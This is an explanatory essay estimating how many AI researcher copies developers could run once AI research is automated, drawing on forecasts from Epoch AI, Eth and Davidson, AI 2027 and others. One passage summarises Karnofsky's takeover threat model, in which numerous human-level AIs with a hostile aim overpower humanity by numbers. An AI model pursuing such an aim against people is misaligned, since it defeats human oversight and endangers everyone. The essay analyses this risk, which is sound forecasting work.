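# Compute overhang when AI research becomes automated

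## What the compute overhang is and why training a model creates one

Compute is the processing power that AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get from large stocks of specialised chips. They use it to train models, test research ideas and run finished models for customers. In discussions of automated AI research, a compute overhang is the surplus compute a developer has when AI systems become able to do its researchers' work. The surplus is whatever exceeds the compute needed to run as many AI researchers as the developer has human ones. If it is large, a company with a thousand human researchers can have a hundred thousand AI researchers, or a few million, almost as soon as it decides to.

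The size of that workforce comes from a single division:

N = K / c

Here K is the compute the developer can devote to running AI researchers, and c is the inference compute (compute used to run a trained model) needed to match the work of one full-time human researcher. N is the number of researcher-equivalents the developer can run, and the overhang is large when N far exceeds the number of human researchers.

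Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers can free up 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and that running one researcher-equivalent takes two chips. The company can then run N = 50,000 researcher-equivalents. Matching the human staff uses 2,000 chips, and the other 98,000 are the overhang. If a researcher-equivalent takes 100 chips instead, N drops to 1,000 and there is no overhang. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the overhang depends on c, the compute needed per researcher-equivalent, which forecasters have to estimate for a system that can do the whole job.

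In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), the forecasting researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call such a system ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. A system must fully automate AI R&D to qualify, so an AI that writes most of the code while people choose the experiments does not.

They worry that ASARA could then start a feedback loop. ASARA finds better algorithms, which make the AI researchers smarter or let them run on less compute, and those researchers find the next improvement sooner. If each round is faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The overhang determines how many AI researchers are at work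 when the loop starts.

### Older meanings of the term

The idea that hardware could build up before the software for AI exists is older than modern language models. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, which argued that an early AI takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. They reasoned that chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right software, so the longer the search takes, the more cheap chips there are when it ends. Salamon (2011) made a related point about speed, which was that biological minds run at a fixed rate, while software minds could move to whatever hardware is available.

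Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this a "computing overhang". They imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to work out. When someone finally works them out, "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" are available to run them, and AIs copied across all that hardware might soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' 2018 reference page, *Hardware overhang*, gives a similar definition and adds that if the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AIs stay rare.

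In this older picture, the surplus comes from delay. One participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raised a good objection when they wondered why the hardware would still be unused. If extra chips are cheap and make an AI better, its developers should have bought them long before it reached human level.

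That seems right, and it is a strong objection to an overhang made of neglected chips. It is a much weaker objection to the overhang that concerns Eth and Davidson, which arises because a developer uses a huge number of chips to train one model but needs only a few of them to run a copy.

"Overhang" has another meaning in debates about pausing AI. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while chip factories kept working, someone could then jump straight to a training run far bigger than any before it. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post about how people talk past each other when using the term, suggests that the best candidate for a standard definition is the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. The post still favors defining the term each time or dropping it. One reply lists several other meanings, including the one that matters for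 automated research, which is the asymmetry between the compute needed to build an advanced AI and the compute needed to run one.

Mixing these up can lead to bad policy arguments. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says some people worried about AI once argued for going faster. They reasoned that if the smartest AIs always needed a sizeable share of the world's chips to run, there would be no backlog of hardware and no sudden leap. The page rejects the argument, mainly because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. The premise is also flawed, because racing ahead means ever larger training runs, and a model that took an entire cluster to train needs only a small fraction of that cluster to run.

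### Why training leaves a surplus

We can estimate how small that share is with some rough arithmetic. A language model is a big collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token.

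Training a model with P parameters takes more operations per token than running it. The chips first process the token as they would when running the model, which takes 2P operations. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4P more. The total is about 6P operations per token, or 6PD for a training run on D tokens.

If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster is performing 6PD/T operations every second. Now let the same cluster run the finished model at 2P operations per token. The number of tokens it can produce each second is

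(6PD / T) ÷ 2P = 3D / T

and P has dropped out. Model size makes no difference here, because a model ten times larger costs ten times more to train on the same text and also ten times more to run.

Suppose a training run processes 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Afterwards, the cluster can generate about 5 million tokens per second. If each copy (one running instance of the model) writes 10 tokens per second, the cluster can run roughly 500,000 copies at once. That rate is about 450 words a minute, faster than most people read. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not taken from a published forecast.

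The cluster can run half a million copies of the model without extra hardware because it was already doing similar work during training. To get through 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, it had to process 1.7 million tokens per second. Running the model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it.

The formula assumes that chips are as productive when they generate text as when they train, but they are usually less productive when generating. In training, a chip can work on all the tokens of a document in parallel, but in generation each token has to wait for the one before it, and the chip loses a lot of time fetching parameters from memory. Running many copies on the same chips recovers some of the lost productivity. So 500,000 is best read as near the upper limit for those inputs. It counts copies, which may think faster or slower than a person, so converting it to a number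 of researchers would also require estimating how many tokens a day of research takes.

The pseudonymous devrandom reached a larger estimate in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) by starting from the speed of an actual chip. One H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. At 40 tokens per second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. At 10 tokens per second, it could run 4.8 million, over nine times the figure above, even though Llama 3 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

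Nearly all of the difference comes from T. A cluster of that size needs only a week or two to train a model that small, and using 11 days instead of 100 in the formula gives almost exactly devrandom's result. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how fast the developer's chips could complete a training run, whether or not the developer used them on one for months.

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson similarly estimated that a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. These estimates probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another, because anyone who compares the compute needed to train a model with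 the compute needed to run it will get a similar number.

### Why the number grows

Developers do not want to wait years for a model, so the training time T stays at some months. The number of copies then rises with D, the amount of training text, which is why hundreds of thousands of copies would become millions.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites the standard finding that developers with more training compute should increase parameters and text by about the same factor. With nine times the compute, a developer trains a model three times larger on three times as much text. Each copy takes three times as much compute to run, but the cluster is nine times larger, so it can run three times as many copies. Each further increase in size widens this gap between the compute needed to train a model and to run a copy. A reader commenting on AI Impacts'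 blog made the same point about GPT-4, guessing that it took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run.

Under this rule, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the number of copies would slightly more than double each year and grow nearly tenfold in three years, from 500,000 to about 5 million. That fits Eth and Davidson's forecast fairly well.

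Developers could depart from this rule. If they ran out of useful text, D would stop growing, and the number of copies would stay the same even as models and clusters grew. If they trained on more text than the rule recommends, which lets a smaller model match a larger one, the number of copies would rise faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate a much steeper growth rate, with the "AI population" growing about 25-fold a year. Efficiency gains account for a factor of 10. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The growing stock of chips accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5. The 25-fold figure is how many times more copies of an equally capable model developers could run a year later. Applied to automated research, it describes how the workforce might grow in the year after ASARA arrives,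 if those trends held. It does not give the size of the workforce at the start, because the first ASARA will by definition be a new model rather than a cheaper version of an existing one.

The research group Epoch AI calls the underlying property "train once, deploy many". A developer can spend a billion dollars training one model because every copy benefits, whereas nobody would spend that much educating one person, who can't be copied. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

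Epoch AI concludes from this that AI has increasing returns to scale. It assumes that running twice as many copies doubles output, and that a developer can trade some inference compute for more training compute and get the same output. Together, these assumptions imply that output is proportional to inference compute times some power of training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work puts that power at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If it is exactly 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because having twice as many copies doubles it and having better copies doubles it again. The trade only works over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, so returns cannot keep increasing forever.

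The second assumption also affects the overhang, because it means developers partly choose c. A developer can use more compute in training to get a model that needs little compute to run. Or it can reach the same ability sooner, with a smaller training run, by letting each copy reason for longer. In that case, the first systems to automate research could use up much of the surplus.

### Two earlier estimates

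Work from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argued that the compute used to train a model could then run a large population of AIs before Eth and Davidson did. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky used this argument to claim that AI could overpower humanity by numbers alone, without being smarter than people. He argued that AIs with roughly human skills and a hostile aim would be a problem for all of civilisation if there were about as many of them as humans.

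Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, developed the idea into a full economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In a sample calculation reproduced in a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, training a human-level AI takes four months and 10³² operations, measured by how many the job would have required with 2020 algorithms. The training cluster therefore performs about 10²⁵ operations per second. If a tenth of that goes to AIs doing software research, and each needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cluster can run about 100 million of them at once.

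This is 200 times the half million copies in the illustration above, and it uses only a tenth of the cluster. The difference comes from the assumed ratio of training compute to running compute. In Davidson's example, the compute for one training run could run a single AI for about 300 million years. The compute for the run on 15 trillion tokens could run a single copy for about 140,000 years. Davidson assumes that human-level AI takes an enormous amount of compute to train but little to run, whereas the lower figure uses the proportions of language models that companies have trained. For a system that resembles today's models, the lower figure looks like the better starting point.

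## How many AI researchers a developer could run

The estimates so far start from the cluster that trained a model, but forecasters can also start from the chips a developer uses to run its models. They divide the number of tokens those chips can generate in a day by the number it takes to do a day of human work. This is still N = K / c, with K and c both in tokens per day. Public information about a company's chips gives a reasonable idea of K, so most of the uncertainty is in c.

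### Counting OpenAI's tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its model GPT-5. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's chips could do as much work as about 1.1 million H100s. Around 44% of that capacity, equal to 480,000 H100s, went to running models. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed when they generate text, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

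An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, and customers who connect their own software to the model add another quarter, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

A person's working day is harder to express in tokens. Epoch AI's simplest estimate assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. That is roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would cover 80 million workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought, but GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing it, and it needs many more on other tasks.

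Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 uses on real work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take people. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would cover 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

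Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. ASARA would not have that limit in AI research, but it might need more tokens for a day's work than GPT-5 needs on the tasks it can do.

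Older forecasts often compared chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, then 10²⁵ operations a day is enough for only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is 70 times larger, though it describes the gap as around 500 times, which looks like a slip. The brain-based number is lower because today's models do much less arithmetic per word than this figure assumes for a brain. If GPT-5 wrote at the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, it would perform 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, at least 200 times fewer than 10¹⁵. For systems built like today's, token counts are probably the better guide, because researchers can measure them, while the brain's operations per second are a guess.

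Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied Epoch AI's method to AI research in particular. The 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, so this is not a fully independent check on the earlier estimates. They put OpenAI's capacity at roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. For a researcher's day they used results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division gives

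10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

They start with about half as many tokens as Epoch AI but get nearly three times as many workers, because Epoch AI's median of 2.7 million tokens per working day is over five times the RE-Bench figure. The RE-Bench figure may well be too low, since it measures how much the models wrote in eight hours, whether or not their work was as good as a human expert's day.

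The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If it needs ten times as much for the same day's work, the 20 million becomes 2 million.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the background work for the scenario, estimates how many AI researchers such a company could run.

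Dean projects that the leading company will have 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and 15 million by the end of the year, and will use 6% of them to run AI researchers. Dean keeps this share small because the company would already have plenty of research labour, and running more of it would take chips away from experiments. In early 2027, 6% is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI was using for all its customers in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. By late 2027, the company also uses 35% of its compute for research experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training runs and 13% for serving customers.

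Epoch AI counted operations, but Dean's calculation uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Copies on the same chip can share one fetch of the model's parameters, but each copy has its own stored record of the text it is working on, which the chip also has to fetch for every token.

This creates a trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. Dean calculates this trade-off for 1,000 chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027, each with the bandwidth of 200 H100s. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

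To run as many copies as possible, the company fills each chip's memory with the records of 440 copies. The chip then has to read 16 terabytes for all 440 copies to write one token each. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so it can do this 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens per second.

To make the copies faster, the company can instead spread the model over ten chips that serve only ten copies. Together the chips read about 5.3 terabytes per round, at ten times the speed, and each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second. But the 1,000 chips then run only 1,000 copies.

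Each copy now runs thirty times faster, but total output falls about fifteenfold, from 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Only ten copies share each fetch of the parameters, down from 440. A company might still accept the lower output for work in which each step depends on the previous one.

Dean's forecast lies between these extremes. In early 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, but these AIs are superhuman coders that cannot yet do all of a researcher's work. The scenario reaches a superhuman AI researcher in the third quarter, when the company runs 500,000 copies at 360 tokens per second, which is the closest match to the workforce on ASARA's first day. By the last quarter the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, because it has more chips than at the start of the year and better algorithms have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters.

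*Compute Forecast* gives inconsistent figures for the end of the year. Its summary gives about 1 million copies thinking at 500 words per second, while its table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens (roughly 320 words) per second. The table's figures are safer to use because they follow from the chip calculation.

The early-2027 figures also look too high once the chips' arithmetic speed is taken into account. At two operations per parameter, 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second to write 230 tokens per second each. The chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²¹ at their full rated speed, using four-bit numbers. They would have to run at almost 90% of that speed, but Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% for current systems. The forecast is therefore probably too high by a factor of three or more for a model of that size. The problem mostly disappears by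 the end of 2027, when the model is five times smaller.

### Comparing the forecast with actual compute

Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents during 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure of how much power its data centres use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives an estimate of 1.64 million based on OpenAI's cloud spending.

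Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that plans and outside forecasts pointed to roughly fourfold growth in compute in 2026. Steady growth at that rate would give OpenAI an average of about 3.8 million H100-equivalents over the year and 7 million by the end, almost exactly what Dean forecast. However, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $30 billion to $40 billion in Dean's tables.

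This growth also makes Chan and colleagues' figure of 10 trillion tokens a day look low for late 2026. If OpenAI has 7 million H100-equivalents and still uses about half of them to run models, it has seven times the inference compute that Epoch AI counted in 2025. The number of tokens would rise by less if the models now need more compute per token. But counting H100-equivalents can understate growth in the capacity to run models, because the unit measures arithmetic and not memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold.

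The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates more than its view of compute growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", although its quantitative measures overall were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's rate. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had already pushed the forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay, moving lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

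Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that adjusting its compute numbers generally wouldn't change the story much. A change in dates matters more for the overhang. If chips arrive on schedule and automated researchers arrive a year or two late, the developer will have more chips to run them on than the scenario assumed.

### Putting the estimates in one unit

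Dean's forecast of 300,000 copies and Chan and colleagues' forecast of 20 million researchers are closer than they look, because Dean's copies work around the clock at many times human speed. At 230 tokens per second each, the copies write about 6 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is equivalent to 12 million researchers, or about 40 per copy. On the same basis, the half a million slower copies from the training-cluster calculation are equivalent to just under 900,000 researchers.

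The table converts each estimate in three ways, using human thinking speed, the RE-Bench average, and the top of the range that Epoch AI took from METR's tasks.

| Estimate | Tokens per day | Researchers at 240,000 tokens a day | At 500,000 | At 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 19 trillion | 79 million | 38 million | 2.4 million |
| Chan and colleagues, OpenAI in 2026 | 10 trillion | 42 million | 20 million | 1.3 million |
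| Dean, early 2027 | 6 trillion | 25 million | 12 million | 750,000 |
| Dean, third quarter of 2027 | 16 trillion | 65 million | 31 million | 1.9 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 22 trillion | 93 million | 45 million | 2.8 million |

The choice of token estimate changes the number of researchers by a factor of four at most, while the choice of how to convert tokens into researchers can change it by a factor of 33. So most of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as one researcher. The token estimates agree partly by coincidence, since Epoch AI and Chan et al. both count all the chips that OpenAI uses to run models, while Dean counts 6% of a much larger company's.

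Recent data from OpenAI suggests that 500,000 tokens is too few for a day's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday in mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Average spending must then be above $900 a day, or roughly $300 per agent-workday. By comparison, 500,000 tokens would cost $5 at the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5.

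Newer models may cost more per token, but reading probably accounts for part of the gap. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), teams of Claude agents wrote a median of 1.29 million tokens per paper but used 126 million in total, mostly by rereading text that the system had already processed and stored. Rereading stored text is much cheaper than writing, but agents do so much of it that counting only output tokens understates the cost. For agents like today's, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range looks more realistic than the middle.

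Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Even the smallest number in the table is 75 times that, and cutting it by a further factor of three, to allow for Dean's optimism about chip speeds, still leaves 250,000.

OpenAI runs nowhere near that many agents for research today, partly because the agents still need people to direct them. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. ASARA would need none, so compute would replace human attention as the main limit on how many agents the company could run.

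## What could make the overhang small

The estimates of millions of AI researchers assume that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job will cost about as much to run as today's models. The first one could cost a thousand times more. Even if it is cheap, the developer already uses its chips for other work. And by the time such an AI exists, AI may have been taking over research for years and using up the surplus compute.

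### The first AI researchers may be expensive to run

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first ASARA might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then match only a few thousand experts. Leading companies already employ thousands of researchers, so there might be no overhang on the first day.

The overhang could be small because reasoning models often do better when they write longer chains of thought before they answer, which takes more compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* mentions a cost of about $3,400 per puzzle on a visual reasoning test that people find easy.

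OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of how expensive ASARA could be before the overhang disappeared. If the company put a tenth of its planned $50 billion for compute into AI researchers and had 2,000 human ones (the tenth and the 2,000 are guesses), it would spend $2.5 million a year on AI researchers for each human one, or $10,000 per working day. At roughly $300 per agent-workday, $10,000 buys about 33 agent-workdays. If it took that many to match a researcher's day, the company could run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, and the overhang would disappear. If it took ten, the company could run about 6,700 AI researchers, and if it took a thousand, it could run 67.

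The size of the overhang also depends on how automation is defined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) counts AI research as automatable only when AI matches human researchers at equal cost. On that definition, a developer has an overhang as soon as its budget for running AI researchers exceeds what it pays its human ones. ASARA has no cost condition, so it could arrive earlier, and developers could have far fewer AI researchers at first.

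However much compute the AI needs at first, the amount should fall quickly. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, the midpoint between a doubling time of eight months for training and one of about four months for running a model. At that rate, a thousandfold excess would take ten doublings, or five years, to eliminate.

Market prices have fallen faster than that. Cottier and colleagues' *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a thousandfold excess would last between one year and just over three. Inference Magazine reports a 240-fold drop in two years for GPT-4-class models, and at that rate the excess would last two and a half years.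 But prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, so these figures overstate what better software could do on a fixed stock of chips.

The developer also doesn't have to wait for the full thousandfold fall in cost. If it starts with just enough compute to match its human staff, a tenfold fall gives it ten AI researchers for every human one. That takes 20 months if costs halve every six months, and between four months and about a year at the rates Cottier and colleagues found. High running costs would therefore probably delay a large workforce by a year or two rather than prevent it.

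Weaker AIs would also reduce the shortage. If a model matches an expert only when it thinks a thousand times longer than usual, the same chips can run a thousand times as many copies that think for the usual time. Those copies would be available earlier and could do the easier parts of research. Suppose 1% of a researcher's work needs the thousandfold effort and ordinary copies can do the rest at human speed. The work then takes about 11 times as much compute on average as it would if ordinary copies could do all of it, so chips that can run ten million ordinary copies could do the work of about 900,000 researchers.

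Once expert-level work is cheap, the developer could also spend as much on each task as expert-level work used to cost, and perhaps get work that no human could match. A count of researcher-equivalents leaves this out.

### The chips are already in use

One argument is that there is no surplus of compute, because AI companies leave few chips idle and a chip that runs an AI researcher has to be taken from an experiment, a training run or a paying customer.

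Events at OpenAI in August 2026 support the first half of that. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop, so most of the freed chips had another use within days. This also shows how fast a company can move chips to whatever it now finds most useful. That is enough for an overhang, even if no chips are idle, as long as AI researchers are a better use of some of them.

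Inference Magazine argues that a lab's chips often won't be available to run AI researchers. It guesses that an AI lab spends about 60% of its compute on customers, 20% on its largest training run, 10% on experiments and 10% on everything else. The lab can't fill its training cluster with AI researchers, because it would then have nowhere to train the next model. The AI researchers would therefore have to take compute from experiments, which the magazine considers the real bottleneck. It quotes Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the company's Gemini program would go about five times faster with ten times more compute. The magazine concludes that the lab shouldn't run any copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

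A toy model can test this. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let research output be

R = (H + x/c)^a × (K − x)^(1−a)

Here H is the number of human researchers, and K is now all the compute that the developer uses for research. The developer moves an amount x of this compute from experiments to AI researchers, each of which needs c of it. Total research labour is then H + x/c, and K − x is left for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. In this model, AI researchers are exactly as good as human ones.

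Moving compute adds labour and removes experiments. Taking the logarithm of R and differentiating with respect to x gives the net effect:

a / (cH + x) − (1 − a) / (K − x)

At x = 0, this is positive if

K / (cH) > (1 − a) / a

so running copies pays once K/(cH) passes that threshold. Output peaks where the net effect is zero, which makes the best share of compute for AI researchers

x / K = a − (1 − a)cH / K

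The ratio K/(cH) measures the size of the overhang because it is the number of AI researchers that the research compute could run per human researcher. With a = 0.5, running copies becomes worthwhile once the ratio exceeds 1, which is as soon as there is any overhang.

For the company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, the ratio is 50 if an AI researcher needs two chips. The company should then use 49% of its chips to run 24,500 AI researchers, which makes output 3.6 times higher. If an AI researcher needs 50 chips, the ratio is 2 and the best share is 25%, which runs only 500 AI researchers and raises output by 6%. At 100 chips each, the company should run no AI researchers. So the magazine's advice is close to right when an AI researcher needs many chips, but it is a serious mistake when one needs only a few.

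The value of a is uncertain. If ten times the compute makes research five times faster, as Douglas guessed, then 10^(1−a) = 5 and a is about 0.3. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55.

| Value of a | Ratio at which copies start to pay | Best share at a ratio of 2 | Best share at a ratio of 50 |
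|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (from Douglas's guess) | 2.3 | 0% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 0.8 | 33% | 54% |

Even the magazine's own evidence therefore supports giving AI researchers more than a quarter of research compute once the overhang is large. AI 2027 forecasts that in late 2027, 6% of compute will go to AI researchers and 35% to experiments, which fits a value of about 0.15.

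One of the model's two weak points is that it treats all researchers as equal, whereas Inference Magazine compares AI researchers with the best humans. If a lab can run only 100 experiments and its best people already have 100 excellent ideas, a thousand researchers with slightly worse ideas contribute nothing by thinking of more.

But besides thinking of experiments, researchers write code, find bugs, watch training runs and reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI found that its agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of that output. The company is already using compute for a large amount of AI labour that barely competes with its best researchers' ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to run zero copies.

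Extra thinking can also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. A fourth setup kept the model thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more the model wrote, the higher its "compute multiplier", a measure of how much it gets out of its compute. This result covers only one model in four settings, but it suggests that inference can partly make up for scarce experiments.

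The toy model's other weakness is that it lets labour replace experiments without limit. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI capabilities and experiment compute may be strong complements, so that more of one helps little without more of the other. In the extreme case, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour. A lab with enough people to keep its chips busy then gains nothing from extra researchers, so it should run no copies, however little they cost. How close real research comes to this extreme also affects how much a large workforce could speed it up.

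A developer could take chips from its customers instead of from its experiments. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) suggests that this will get more expensive. It estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of total AI computing power in late 2025, could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate depends heavily on how much the model reads. If it reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the chips can write 20 billion tokens per second. If it reads 25,000, which is typical for coding agents, they can write 6 billion. If it reads 128,000, they can write only 500 million. An AI researcher that works from long documents and code could therefore need up to forty times as much computing power per token written as one that reads little.

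Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, if supply started at 6 billion tokens per second, demand would take between five months and three years to catch up. These numbers are rough because the demand figures mix large models with small ones.

A shortage would raise the price of tokens, so a developer would give up more revenue by keeping chips for its own research. It might still keep them. If a researcher-equivalent takes ten of today's agent-workdays, its tokens would sell for about $750,000 a year. Inference Magazine puts researchers' salaries at a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars, so the AI researcher could be worth running even if token prices doubled.

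### Automation may use up the surplus first

AI is taking over research gradually. By the time it can do the last human task, the developer may already be running as many AI researchers as it can usefully fit on its chips, so little may change on the day ASARA arrives.

The companies have begun to publish relevant figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work, and how labs allocate compute. Chan and colleagues report that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

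IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, puts the starting share at below 1% in February. It also says that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work in August, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and had Claude study how staff did them. A separate Claude model then graded the level of automation, so the 26% depends partly on how Claude rated its own role.

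OpenAI's heavy use of agents is just as recent. In January the median researcher used them only modestly, and before June the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time.

This still takes up little of OpenAI's compute. If 3,000 people (another guess) used an average of $1,000 a day, the total would be about $1.1 billion a year at customer prices, or 2% of the company's planned spending on compute.

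Anthropic may be further along. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute in one week of July. If most of that was inference, its share could grow only about fourfold before reaching one half, the optimum in the toy model when AI researchers need little compute to run and a = 0.5. Usage has been growing fast enough for the share to reach that level well before full automation.

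Outsiders can't say much more than this. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic from the inside, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

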